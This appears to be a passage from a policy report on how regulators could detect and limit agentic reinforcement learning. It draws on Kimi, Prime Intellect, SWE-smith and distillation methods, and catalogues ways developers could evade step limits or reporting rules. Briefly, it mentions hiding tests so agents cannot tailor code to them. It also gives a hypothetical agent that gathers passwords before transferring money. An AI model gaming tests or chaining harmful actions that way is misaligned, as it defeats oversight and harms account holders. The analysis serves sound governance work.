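The report describes long tasks with tools, sandboxes to run them in and rewards for the outcome, which is enough to establish that Moonshot trained K2 agentically. Moonshot had no reason to hide this, because customers want agents and no law penalised it for training one. Under a rule against agents, Moonshot would have a reason to write a vaguer report, so the openness of current reports is weak evidence about what developers would declare under such a rule.

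### What the report leaves out

The report gives almost no numerical limits for post-training. It does not state the token budgets, the maximum number of turns or tool calls, or any time limit. It also omits the number of reinforcement learning tasks and rollouts, the share of rollouts that involved tools, and the compute used. It describes the number of GitHub issues the team collected only as "a vast amount". The 23,000 tools belong to the fine-tuning data, and the report does not list the tools K2 had during reinforcement learning.

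An inspector could try to estimate the missing figures from K2's context window, which holds about 128,000 tokens. If each tool call and its result took 2,000 tokens, an attempt that kept everything in context could contain about 64 calls. But the 2,000 tokens and the assumption that everything stays in context are both guesses, and software that summarises earlier work would remove the limit.

Some of K2's fine-tuning examples came from K1.5, an earlier Kimi model, and from "other in-house domain-specialized expert models," whose training the report does not describe. If Moonshot had trained one of those expert models as an agent, K2 could have learned some of that model's behavior from the examples. The EU's compute count would not show this, because providers may leave out the compute used to train a parent model used in distillation.

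Moonshot released the weights of both the base and post-trained K2 models, so anyone can measure how much post-training changed the model's behavior. But without a checkpoint from between the imitation and reinforcement learning stages, nobody outside the company can tell how much each stage contributed to that change.

### The successor's nine teachers

*Kimi K3* (July 2026) describes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with a one-million-token context. Moonshot lists agentic reinforcement learning at the million-token scale, with persistent attempts and sandboxes, among its advances. At 2,000 tokens per call, a million tokens would hold 500 calls.

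According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a blog post about the Kimi K3 technical report, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine complete models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Each problem had a token budget, and the model received a reward of −1 for exceeding it. Moonshot started training with the largest budget, then lowered it to get the models that think less. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, another blog post, also describes nine teachers that Moonshot distilled into a single model.

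In that last stage, the final model, the student, attempts tasks and gets a reward for each token, based on how probable the token is under the matching teacher compared with the student. Moonshot could therefore truthfully declare that it made the released model by distillation. The outcome rewards for long tasks went mainly to the nine teachers, and an inspector would learn this only if the rule required a declaration for every model in the released model's ancestry.

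Training and evaluation together created 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 images. That is about 17 times as many sandboxes as Amazon's 122 runs created, and those runs used only a few dozen images each. The sandbox count is not a count of rollouts, because it includes evaluation and because the system can copy a finished sandbox so that grading does not disturb the original.

Moonshot has published its sandbox software, AgentENV, but the repository contains no reinforcement learning code. An outsider looking for a limit on turns would still need to see the training loop, where such a limit would normally be.

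### Numbers a rule could require

A rule could ask for five quantities. *Kimi K2* gives no figures for four of them and describes the fifth only in general terms.

| Quantity | What Moonshot published for K2 | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum turns per rollout | No figure | One turn can contain several tool calls |
| Tool calls per rollout | No figure | One call can run a script with hundreds of commands |
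| Tokens per rollout | Budgets by type of task, without figures | Summaries of earlier work, if only the text in view counts |
| Wall-clock time per episode | No figure | Pauses, queues and the speed of the chips |
| When the reward arrives | One reward for a whole response | Extra rewards for partial progress |

A turn is one model output followed by the environment's reply. The maximum number of turns is only a setting in the trainer's code, so the developer would also have to report the median and longest attempts from the trajectories, at several points in the run. In the run by Chen and colleagues, tool calls rose from 20 to 51, so an early sample would have understated later tool use.

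The rule should also define a rollout as the whole attempt, from the prompt to the final reward, however many rounds it spans. K3's trainer stops generating when a set fraction of the attempts have finished, and the rest continue in the next round. A developer that logged each round's part of an attempt as its own rollout could report 30 calls for an attempt that took 90.

A declared token limit can also understate the length of an attempt. When Moonshot tested K3 on a web-browsing benchmark, the software compacted the context each time it passed 300,000 tokens. If a developer trained a model this way and declared a limit of 300,000 tokens, the figure would cover what the model could see at one time but not the whole attempt. The rule should count every token that the model generates or reads for the first time.

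Wall-clock time is the least informative of the five about what a model learned. According to the blog post on K3's engineering, the model's own computation can account for about 98 percent of a sandbox's lifetime, so a slow chip makes an episode look long. A paused attempt can also sit idle between rounds. But unlike with the other numbers, an inspector could compare the developer's figure with one from somebody else, because whoever runs the computers can record when each sandbox started and stopped.

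### Why the discount factor is a poor substitute

Textbook reinforcement learning already has a measure of how far ahead a system looks. It uses the discount factor γ, which makes a reward k steps away count for γᵏ of its value. Added up over all future steps, the weights come to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

Researchers call this total the effective horizon. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away then counts for about 37 percent of its value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent. A developer would need to declare more than γ.

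The formula for training K2 shows why this would not work. For each problem x, the model produces K responses, and training minimises the average over those responses of

[ r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ log( π(y|x) ÷ π_old(y|x) ) ]²

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y, and r̄(x) is the average reward of the group. The fraction is the probability of the response under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The expression is zero when the logarithm equals (r − r̄) ÷ τ. Training therefore makes a response more probable if it scored above the average and less probable if it scored below, and a larger τ makes the changes smaller.

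The formula contains no γ and no count of steps. It applies one number, r, to the entire response, whether the response is a paragraph of algebra or a repair that took a hundred commands. This amounts to γ = 1, for which 1 ÷ (1 − γ) has no finite value. A developer would declare the same γ for both kinds of training.

A developer who used a discount would not reveal much more by declaring it. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the only reward is 1 for success at the end. A success after 10 steps is then worth 0.90, and one after 100 steps is worth 0.37. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the discount would cancel out if every attempt in the group took the same number of steps. If the lengths differed, shorter successes would get more credit than longer ones. Either way, the trainer could still credit the first action of a 300-step attempt with the final result, so γ works more as a preference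 for quick solutions than as a limit on length.

The length of an episode limits the distance between an action and its reward. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, a page about a research agent, describes the same arrangement, in which the agent receives rewards for correct solutions and learns from the full trajectory. If an episode can last 20 calls, the first call can be at most 19 calls away from the last.

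Reward timing can't replace episode length either. In K3's distillation stage, the student receives a reward at every token, so the horizon measured by reward timing is as short as possible, even though the student may be working through a long task with tools. A rule should require both numbers and give more weight to episode length.

### Osogami's limit as a rule on training

A rule on training could use the limit that Osogami proposes for deployed agents, which allows T steps in a row once experience shows that T − 1 steps carry very low risk. Osogami argues that people choose which actions an agent may take, so they can exclude any that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. A few of the remaining actions in a row are probably still safe, but nobody can be sure of that for a sequence of thousands or millions that an AI has optimised.

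Much earlier work on safe AI judges an action by the state of the world in which the agent takes it. Osogami considers this impractical for catastrophic risks, because nobody can observe the whole state of the world or list the warning signs in advance. Actions are much easier to record, so Osogami proposes judging only the sequence of actions, regardless of the starting state. When the agent reaches a limit, it must consult a human.

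The developer would submit to an authority the list of permitted actions, the limit on autonomous steps, an explanation of how it counts steps, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The developer could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and ignore the tokens the model writes while thinking. When several agents work together, their actions form a graph, and the limit applies to the size of the whole graph. Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

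The step from T − 1 to T relies on the assumption that risk rises gradually, which is doubtful when earlier actions prepare for a later one. An agent could spend 19 actions harmlessly opening accounts and gathering passwords, then transfer the money on the twentieth. Osogami concedes that length does not measure risk directly and argues only that longer limits allow more dangerous sequences. This argument is a reasonable basis for a precaution, but it does not justify any particular value of T.

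Applied to training, the proposal would forbid rollouts longer than T. Unlike a cap on use, this limit would still have an effect after someone downloads the weights, because a model that never learned to work for long periods would not gain that ability without further training.

The safety evidence, however, would have to be of a different kind, because a model that takes 200 actions in a sealed sandbox rarely harms anyone while it does so. The danger is in what the model can do once released. The authority would therefore need to test models trained on such rollouts, since evidence that past rollouts of T − 1 steps were harmless would not show what those models can do.

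The developer would also choose what counts as an action. Osogami expects developers to define actions in a way that lets agents do useful work, and thinks that listing them is itself good for safety. But under a limit on length, a developer also has a reason to make each action larger. If each command-line call counts as one action, the model can submit a script that performs 50 operations as a single action. A training rule would need the authority to set a standard unit for each type of tool.

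### Would 20 tool calls separate tools from agents?

If the authority prohibited reinforcement learning with more than 20 tool calls per rollout, training on single answers to mathematics questions would be legal because it involves no tool calls. Training a model to use a calculator two or three times would also be legal. The SWE-World agents, with up to 150 turns per task, would be well over the limit. The run by Chen and colleagues would start at the limit and exceed it during training, so the developer would have to cap the number of calls from the start. Moonshot's report doesn't include enough information to tell whether K2's training would have been legal.

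The line would also miss agents. A model working on a long task repeatedly reads the last result, decides what to do and issues the next command. It can practise this cycle in 15-call episodes, and ordinary software can then keep it running for 1,000 calls, with a summary of earlier work in place of the full history. Each stretch would be much like a short task for the model. Moonshot says that training K3 across several domains and effort levels gave it a general ability to combine skills and made it reliable on long tasks. If so, episode length is only one source of the ability to do long tasks. How well models trained only on short episodes handle long tasks has to be tested, and probably varies with the task.

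A developer could also split long tasks into pieces that stay within the limit. Sandboxes like K3's can save their state in about 133 milliseconds and resume in 49, so the developer could save a 100-call repair after every 20 calls and start separate training episodes from each saved point. The model would still practise every part of the repair. The developer would need some way to score the unfinished pieces, such as a second model that judges progress. An inspector might notice episodes that begin with half-repaired code, so the declaration should include how each episode starts.

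Like the treaty's whitelist, the rule would also need to cover the transcripts used in fine-tuning, because K2's team reports that its synthetic examples significantly improved the model's tool use.

The line would also prohibit some harmless training. A model learning to prove theorems may call a proof checker hundreds of times, and a model learning chess makes dozens of moves per game, but all they can do in their environments is submit proofs or move pieces. An agent that takes eight steps with a browser and a bank account is more worrying. Length would work better alongside a description of the tools and a count of the different environments the developer used. K3's 1.5 million images are more striking on that last measure than any number of steps.

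A limit of zero tool calls, like a whitelist entry that allows only one reply per prompt, would be easier to enforce, but it would prohibit the calculator, which many people would consider too great a loss. With a limit of 20, the authority has to define the unit, audit the trajectories and watch for tasks split into pieces. That work may be acceptable if the limit is used only to decide who gets a closer look, not which models are legal.

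As part of this closer look, the authority could give the finished model similar tasks that need about 10, 50 and 200 calls and record where its success rate collapses. If a model with a declared maximum of 20 calls still succeeds at 200, then either training on short trajectories generalised to longer tasks, or the declaration is false or incomplete. The test cannot show which, but it would give the inspector a specific reason to ask for the trajectories.

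## Training environments as evidence: Prime Intellect's Environments Hub

Prime Intellect publishes much more than Moonshot, which keeps its training code private. Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, a public registry from which anyone can download and use environments. The company also sells hosted training and sandboxes, and it trained a model, INTELLECT-2, on rollouts from computers it did not control.

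The Hub distributes environments as Python packages built with verifiers, Prime Intellect's open-source library. According to the company's *Verifiers*, an environment contains a dataset of tasks, a harness and a reward function. The harness is the program that runs the model, gives it tools and controls how much of its earlier work the model sees. An inspector can read all of this as code, which is more exact than a report like Moonshot's.

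### A web-search environment

In the wiki-search environment, a model answers trivia questions by looking things up in a set of wiki pages. In the code on Mintlify's *wiki search* documentation page, `tools=[search_pages, view_sections, read_section]` gives the model three tools, and `max_turns=10` limits it to ten turns. A second language model, called a judge, then compares the answer with a reference answer. The reward is 1 if the judge's reply contains "yes" and 0 otherwise. A judge is useful here because a correct answer can be written in more than one way, such as "Obama" or "Barack H. Obama".

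Together, these lines show that reinforcement learning on wiki-search would be agentic, because the model can take several steps and receives one reward at the end for all of them. The reward function alone would not show this, since the same function could grade a quiz with one reply per question.

A training run's configuration can override the step limit in the package. Mintlify's *prime rl* gives a ready-made configuration for training on wiki-search with prime-rl, Prime Intellect's training software. It sets `max_turns = 5`, which replaces the package's limit of ten. For a run with this configuration, an inspector who read only the package would report twice the real limit. A developer could just as easily raise the limit.

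### A software repair task

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, a blog post from July 2026, describes 23 sets of tasks that work with the company's software. Together they contain about 365,000 tasks, mostly in software engineering and web search. One of the sets, Scale-SWE, has 17,202 tasks in which a model repairs Python code.

Each task is a row in a dataset. One row shown on Hugging Face comes from pull request 671 (a proposed code change) to the software library auth0-python. The row contains the address of a container image, the working directory, the version of the code before the change, a description of the problem and the original fix. It also lists the tests that should go from failing to passing, and those that should pass both before and after the fix.

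Prime Intellect outlines the code that typically surrounds such a row. A `setup` function prepares the repository inside the container, and `finalize` saves the agent's changes when it stops. The reward function, `solved`, then restores the tests and runs them. The package hides the tests until then because an agent that could read them might tailor its code to them. An inspector who examined only the container image might therefore find no grader.

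The input to `solved` is a strong sign of agentic training. The function receives the runtime, the computer on which the agent worked, so the model normally has to change something on that computer to earn the reward. By contrast, a toy example in Prime Intellect's *Tasksets* asks for the sum of two numbers, and its reward function only compares the model's last reply with the right answer.

### Why the task set is not enough

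The Scale-SWE row doesn't limit the number of steps or specify the tools. Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1*, which introduced a redesign of the library in July 2026, explains why. The new version separates the task set (what to do) from the harness (how the model works on it) and the runtime (where the work takes place), so a developer can run the same task set with a harness that has no tools or with a complete coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex.

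Supplying tools through the harness instead of the task set is convenient for developers, but it makes the task set weaker evidence of agentic training. For example, *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training Prime Intellect's 106-billion-parameter model using DeepDive, a collection of difficult research questions that then came with tools to search the web, open pages and submit an answer. The 2026 version contains only questions and scoring, and the harness supplies the search tool, so an inspector who found only that task set would see no tools.

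The step limit can be in several places. Senghaas and colleagues capped their software tasks at 200 turns, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) set the same limit in its training setup. An example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* limits tool use to 25 rounds in the trainer's settings. Time limits are no more reliable. For tasks in the popular Harbor format, Prime Intellect's software ignores the task's time limits unless the user turns them on, because a slow computer would otherwise make a model look less capable.

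Other signs can be misleading. The programming environment for INTELLECT-3 builds on general code for multi-turn conversations, tool calls and sandboxes, but the model gives only one answer to each problem. The environment used more than 4,000 sandboxes at once just to test those answers. This part of the training was not agentic, despite the shared code and the high sandbox count. The number of commands the model ran in each sandbox would be better evidence.

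That number may be missing from ordinary server logs. Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers across many machines, logs each command that passes through its control system. With thousands of sandboxes, this slowed commands to as much as 2.5 seconds each, so Senghaas and colleagues built a system that sends commands straight to the sandboxes. As a side effect, Kubernetes no longer logs the commands.

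### One package, several uses

Prime Intellect describes training environments and agent evaluations as "basically the same thing", since both consist of tasks, a harness and scoring rules. A developer can also use an environment to produce transcripts for another model to imitate. For example, the instructions for R2E-Gym, a set of coding environments, include a command that runs OpenAI's GPT-4o on 2,000 tasks, with up to 40 steps each, to collect transcripts for fine-tuning. A very similar command runs an evaluation.

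Different software can also read the same files for different purposes. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* explains how to use Harbor tasks in Inspect, a framework for evaluating models. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, turns a folder of Harbor tasks into a dataset and a reward for reinforcement learning. Finding the folder on a developer's computer would not show whether the developer had used it for evaluation or training.

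The uses of environments can be hard to separate even when the recipe is open, as it is for INTELLECT-3. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on 38,400 examples generated from a mix of environments. It then used environments for mathematics, programming, science, logic, web research and software engineering in reinforcement learning, but the report does not give the share of each. The report does say that more agentic environments in the mix should bring further gains. The published recipe therefore shows that INTELLECT-3 had agentic training, but not how much of that training was reinforcement learning. The model's successor, *INTELLECT-3.1*, received additional reinforcement learning that included software engineering and agentic tasks.

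### Connecting a reward to a weight update

To show that a rollout trained the model, an inspector has to trace how its reward was used in the weight update. In INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning, the model attempted each task 16 times. The trainer gave every token in an attempt the same advantage, which was the attempt's reward minus the average reward of the 16 attempts. Unlike GRPO, it did not divide this difference by the standard deviation.

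The trainer also divides each token's probability under the current weights by its probability when the model wrote it. If the ratio is between 0.5 and 5, the trainer multiplies the token's advantage by it; otherwise, it ignores the token. The trainer needs the original probabilities to do this, so they are a useful clue for an inspector.

Prime Intellect's *Environment Hub* explains that the library stores tokens and their log-probabilities when it produces rollouts for training. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a similar tool with two modes. It recommends the mode that does not capture log-probabilities for evaluation and for collecting fine-tuning data. The mode that does capture them is mainly for reinforcement learning, but it is the default and also suits people who only want to observe an agent. Stored log-probabilities therefore suggest reinforcement learning without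 proving it.

The records that prime-rl keeps of a training run are better evidence. According to Prime Intellect's documentation, each launch saves the command and the complete settings, including the one that selects reinforcement learning, distillation or supervised fine-tuning. The software also reports the average number of turns for each environment, and its trace viewer can display the advantage of each token.

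| Record | Reinforcement learning | Evaluation | Generating transcripts to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the attempts | Successive versions of the model in training | The model under test | Often a different, stronger model |
| Log-probabilities | Needed for the update | Not needed | Usually not needed |
| Advantage for each token | Yes | No | No |
| Effect on weights | Changes them during the run | None | Changes them when a model trains on the transcripts |

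The usefulness of these records depends on the run's settings. The file log that holds the rollouts is on by default, but one option turns it off. Checkpoints are off by default to save disk space, so a run can leave thousands of transcripts but no series of weights to compare them with. An operator can also change some settings during a run. The software saves each change in a numbered file, so an inspector would need those files as well as the original settings.

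### What purchases and server accounts would show

Developers can build environments themselves, buy them or download them for free. The Decoder's *Prime Intellect launches an open platform for reinforcement learning environments* reports Prime Intellect's view that large laboratories are spending millions on building and buying private ones. The company has an interest in this claim because it offers the open alternative. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, also describe industrial systems as opaque. They released 45,320 environments, partly because academic groups could not get access to anything comparable.

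Prices at the low end of the market are public. In *SWE-Swiss*, a listing on Algora, a site where companies offer payment for programming work, Prime Intellect offers $400 for a training environment adapted from an existing dataset and $800 for a complete system that generates tasks automatically.

The difference matters when reading purchase records. A contract for a fixed dataset can specify the number of tasks, and an inspector can check the delivery against it. A contract for a generator may cover one item, from which the buyer can make any number of tasks. Contracts for private environments might also mention the intended use, but a buyer who wanted to hide agentic training could plausibly describe the purchase as a set of evaluations. For example, Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* presents a coding benchmark whose tasks take agents 11 hours on average,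 and the company writes that it is interested in such environments for training as well as evaluation.

Software environments can take a lot of data to deliver. R2E-Gym's container images take up 300 to 500 megabytes each. At that size, the 20,000 images behind INTELLECT-3's software tasks would total 6 to 10 terabytes if they shared no data. The registry's operator could log who downloaded which images and when. But Prime Intellect keeps about 135,000 images in a registry next to its sandboxes, so a customer might use thousands of them without downloading any to its own computers.

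The sandbox provider's accounts would then be more useful, because they could show how many sandboxes there were, which image each one used, and how long each one ran. But they would also include a lot of activity that didn't involve a model. Like Amazon, Prime Intellect tests each task with and without the original fix before accepting it, using a separate sandbox for each test. Testing the 20,181 original Scale-SWE tasks once this way would take about 40,000 sandboxes, more than the average Amazon training run used.

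Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) describes a platform that combines the Hub with hosted training and evaluations. The provider of such a platform could see much more than a provider of environments alone, because it could match the environment a customer chose with the training settings, rollouts and weight updates. This would help more with smaller developers, since the largest laboratories mostly run their own training.

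### How complete an inventory could be

A rule could require developers to list every environment they have. The Hub alone shows how quickly such a list would grow. Senghaas and colleagues counted more than 500 environments there in late 2025, and Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* now advertises over 2,500.

Names are a poor basis for a list of environments because one name can cover several versions. HuggingEnvs offers three example environments, each written for six different frameworks. R2E-Gym has 4,578 tasks in its original selection and 4,522 in Prime Intellect's cleaned version, while Harbor's registry lists an altered copy with 3,328. For software tasks, an inspector could instead match the repository and the exact version of the code from which each task starts. Task counts are ambiguous too. Prime Intellect kept only 6,275 of the 32,079 tasks in another set, SWE-rebench-V2,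 after removing broken or unreliable ones, so a developer could report either figure in good faith.

The verifiers library lets a task set generate new tasks forever, though each run must set a limit. The generator has to produce the same sequence every time, so an inspector with the code and the limit could recreate the tasks. This would be harder when a language model writes the tasks, because the same prompt may not give the same output twice. Terminal-Lego used language models to turn Stack Overflow questions into about 13,800 tasks, and kept only those that worked in a container. For a set like that, the developer would have to save the actual tasks.

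Ordinary software is a larger problem for inspectors. Harbor needs only a script that writes a reward to a file, and the reward can come from the unit tests that programmers write to check their code. Anyone with a tested program can remove a feature or introduce a bug, ask a model to repair the program, and reward the model if the tests pass. Almost every software company therefore has the raw material for agentic training. A list of every possible environment would include much of the world's tested code, so it would not help an inspector.

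A list of the environments a particular run used is more realistic. The trainer has to load each one, so its settings and logs can provide the names, versions and numbers of turns. Even if a supplier hosts the environment, the trainer needs the tokens the model wrote and the reward to compute the update. The developer would therefore have received the tokens and reward for each rollout even if the supplier deleted the environment when the contract ended, and a rule could require the developer to keep them.

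The inspector could then check the list against the sandbox provider's accounts. A run with INTELLECT-3's batch size of 256 tasks and 16 attempts per task, but with only software tasks, would require about 4.1 million attempts for a thousand updates. It would need 8.2 million sandboxes if each attempt used a second one for grading. If the provider had supplied 12 million, the developer would have to account for the other 3.8 million. Checking a task set like Scale-SWE would explain about 40,000 of them. Evaluations, crashes and discarded rollouts might explain the rest, and the developer should have records of those too.

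## Agents trained on recorded transcripts: SWE-smith and distillation

A developer can also train an agent by distillation alone, on recorded sessions of a stronger model. The model being trained needs no sandbox, reward function or rollouts of its own, so the run would not produce most of the records that Prime Intellect's software keeps.

### How SWE-smith made an agent

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) began *SWE-smith* by generating a large number of coding tasks. They built a working container for each of 128 public Python repositories, then broke the code on purpose. Language models introduced errors into some functions, scripts deleted loops or reversed conditions in others, and the team also undid programmers' past changes. They kept a bug only if it made at least one passing test fail, and had a language model write the bug reports. They spent $1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's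 work to produce 50,137 tasks.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted 8,686 of the tasks using SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands. Each step consisted of a thought and an action, and each attempt was limited to 75 steps or $2 of model usage, whichever came first. Of 17,906 attempts, 6,457 (36 percent) solved the task, and Yang and colleagues discarded the rest. Because repeated solutions to easy tasks made the trained model worse, they also kept at most three transcripts per task, which left 5,016 transcripts.

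The team fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on these transcripts. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people had selected for clarity. The fine-tuned model solved 40.2 percent on the first attempt. Yang and colleagues report a gain of 33.4 points, which implies that the original model solved about 7 percent. The fine-tuned model solved more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.6 percent) and GPT-4o (23 percent) did in the same program, but fewer than its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (58.2 percent). Training on only 500 transcripts from weaker teachers was enough to reach 28.2 percent.

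The student could also sustain long attempts, and solved 31 of the issues after 40 or more steps. It typically failed by getting stuck. In more than a quarter of its attempts, it repeated the same kind of action at least ten times in a row, compared with under 4 percent of its teacher's attempts.

Training like this adds little to a developer's compute accounts. *SWE-Next* (2026) does not give a cost, but it describes fine-tuning a model on eight GPUs with 3,700 transcripts from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, each cut off at 32,768 tokens. If all 5,016 SWE-smith transcripts were that long, one pass through them would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP by the European Commission's formula. The developer could make 300 passes before reaching the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty requires a report. Generating the transcripts was also cheap, since Claude's 17,906 attempts, at $2 or less each, cost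 at most about $36,000.

### How close imitation comes to reinforcement learning

Several groups improved on SWE-smith's result without any reinforcement learning of the student. In *SWE-Lego* (2026), training on 18,000 transcripts brought a model of the same size to 52.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), the paper behind the Scale-SWE tasks, describes raising a model from 22 to 64 percent by distillation. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes a two-stage method in which the student learned first from 300,000 transcripts where the teacher could not run any code, and then from 13,000 where it could. Producing the first set did not require containers for running tests.

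The strongest result appears to be 74.3 percent, reported by Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They first put Nemotron 3.5 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, through "midtraining," an extra stage between pre-training and post-training. This stage used 280 billion tokens, mostly code repositories and records of code changes, with agent transcripts making up a tenth of the mixture. They then fine-tuned the model on about 430,000 transcripts, most of them from GLM-5.2, a model made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

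| Source | Student | Training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32B | 5,016 transcripts | 40.2% |
| *SWE-Lego* | Qwen3, 32B | 18,000 transcripts | 52.6% |
| *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* | Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32B | 313,000 transcripts | 62.2% |
| *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* | Qwen3, 30B | Transcripts | 64.0% |
| Singhal and colleagues | Nemotron 3.5 Super, 120B | Midtraining, then 430,000 transcripts | 74.3% |

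*SWE-Master* (2026) provides the closest comparison with reinforcement learning. It started from Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the same base model as SWE-HERO, and trained it first on transcripts and then with reinforcement learning in real environments. The resulting model solved 61.4 percent, slightly less than the 62.2 percent that SWE-HERO reached by imitation alone. An inspector could not tell from these scores which model had undergone reinforcement learning. The scores also do not show that reinforcement learning adds nothing, because the two teams used different transcripts.

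The distance is harder to measure at larger scale. Singhal and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on a smaller model, for 20 updates, and its score barely changed, from 63.2 to 63.0 percent. They consider that too few updates to measure a gain, and found longer runs on the large model too expensive. They also kept the imitation stage short, because very long imitation training can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. So Nvidia seems to regard imitation as preparation for reinforcement learning rather than a replacement.

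They also have a lot of room to improve on harder work. Nemotron 3.5 Super solved 15.7 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks written from scratch. A model can therefore learn by imitation to handle ordinary bug reports competently and still fail at most long projects. An authority that cares mainly about the most capable agents might accept that gap, but the gap between 40 and 74 percent closed in about a year and a half.

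The supervised stage could also fall below the treaty's reporting threshold. Nemotron 3.5 Super uses only 12 billion of its parameters for each token, so fine-tuning it on 100 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. That stage produced a model that scored 72.9 percent without midtraining. Midtraining on 280 billion tokens would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require a report.

The student model still owes some of its skills to reinforcement learning, because it copied them from teachers such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GLM-5.2, which very probably learned them that way. If every developer obeyed a ban on reinforcement learning, students would eventually run out of better teachers. But the ban would take effect slowly, because anyone can already download strong teachers, including the Qwen3-Coder model that generated the SWE-HERO transcripts.

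### When the student acts and the teacher grades

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from situations that the teacher got into. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a training service, explains that when a student makes a mistake its teacher would never make, it ends up in a situation it did not see in training and then makes more mistakes. This may be why SWE-smith's student got stuck in loops, although Yang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

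On-policy distillation, the method that Moonshot used to combine Kimi K3's nine teachers, avoids the problem because the student makes the attempts and the teacher only grades them. The score for a token is

reward = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

Suppose the student gave a token in a command a probability of 0.5, and the teacher would have given it 0.05. The reward is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.6, the reward is about +0.18, and the token becomes slightly more likely. Averaged over everything the student might write, the reward is at most zero, and it reaches zero only when the student behaves exactly like the teacher. (The average with the sign reversed is known as the reverse KL divergence.)

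In on-policy distillation, the teacher only has to score the student's text, which takes much less compute than generating it, and its feedback covers every token instead of arriving once at the end. Thinking Machines cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen3 report, in which a small model scored 67.6 percent on a mathematics contest after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and 74.4 percent after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. Those were mathematics questions, not agent tasks, but Fu, Huang and colleagues, in *The Policy Gradient, Bias, and Variance of OPD*, call the method increasingly common for reasoning and agentic models, citing public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5.

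When the teacher only scores the student's attempts and writes none of its own, an inspector may find no purchased transcripts. The student's attempts are rollouts like those in reinforcement learning, with sandboxes if the task needs them, and the developer can delete them afterwards. The developer also needs the teacher's probabilities for the text the student wrote. It can easily compute these if it has downloaded the teacher's weights, but not if the teacher is a commercial model that returns only text.

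### Would a rule on reinforcement learning apply?

A developer that trains on transcripts would call the method supervised fine-tuning, and would be right. The mathematics is nevertheless close to reinforcement learning. SWE-smith's training maximises

Σᵢ rᵢ · Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where rᵢ is 1 if attempt i passed the tests and 0 if it failed, aₜ is what the teacher wrote at step t, hₜ is everything before it, and π is the student's probability. The simplest form of reinforcement learning uses the same expression, except that the student would have produced the attempts itself. An authority could argue that discarding failed attempts amounts to a reward for the outcome. But by that reasoning, a company that removed broken code from its pre-training data would also be doing reinforcement learning, so the argument covers far too much.

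On-policy distillation is harder to classify, but a rule that covers reinforcement learning algorithms would probably apply to it. Thinking Machines built its version on an existing reinforcement learning script, which needs as little as one changed line. The script still samples attempts the same way and calls the same update function, and the last step of the published procedure is labelled "Train with RL." *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the teacher's probabilities as a reward signal.

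A rule based on rewards for outcomes probably would not cover distillation, because the reward measures resemblance to the teacher and not success at the task. LMSYS (2026), which develops open-source software for AI models, describes a training tool called Miles that lets a developer add distillation to ordinary reinforcement learning, or set the task reward to zero and only distil. Under an outcome-based rule, setting the task reward to zero would make a run exempt, although the student might run the same commands in the same sandboxes.

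A rule based on the discount factor or on reward timing would also miss the method, as it would miss K3's distillation stage. Thinking Machines sets the discount factor to zero. The method also works on unfinished attempts, so a developer who split long tasks to stay within a step limit could use it to score the pieces.

A better rule could cover any training on sequences in which a model uses tools for more than a set number of steps, regardless of what the algorithm is called, which model produced the sequences or how the developer scored them. That would include SWE-smith, on-policy distillation and agentic reinforcement learning. The authority would also have to examine datasets. The EU's summary of training content does not make this easy, because it includes questions about synthetic data but none about agent sessions.

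### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies describe distillation as a legitimate technique, but consider these campaigns malicious because the companies evaded regional restrictions and broke terms of use. Many requests went through intermediaries called "transfer stations," and teams of developers shared premium subscriptions.

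Some of the alleged copying involved agents. The agencies list "agentic functions" among the capabilities that DeepSeek took, and coding and agentic functions among those that StepFun took for its Step 4 model. They accuse Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2, and of distilling software engineering and "reinforcement learning." They don't explain the last term, which could mean that Claude graded the student model's attempts or only that it helped write training code.

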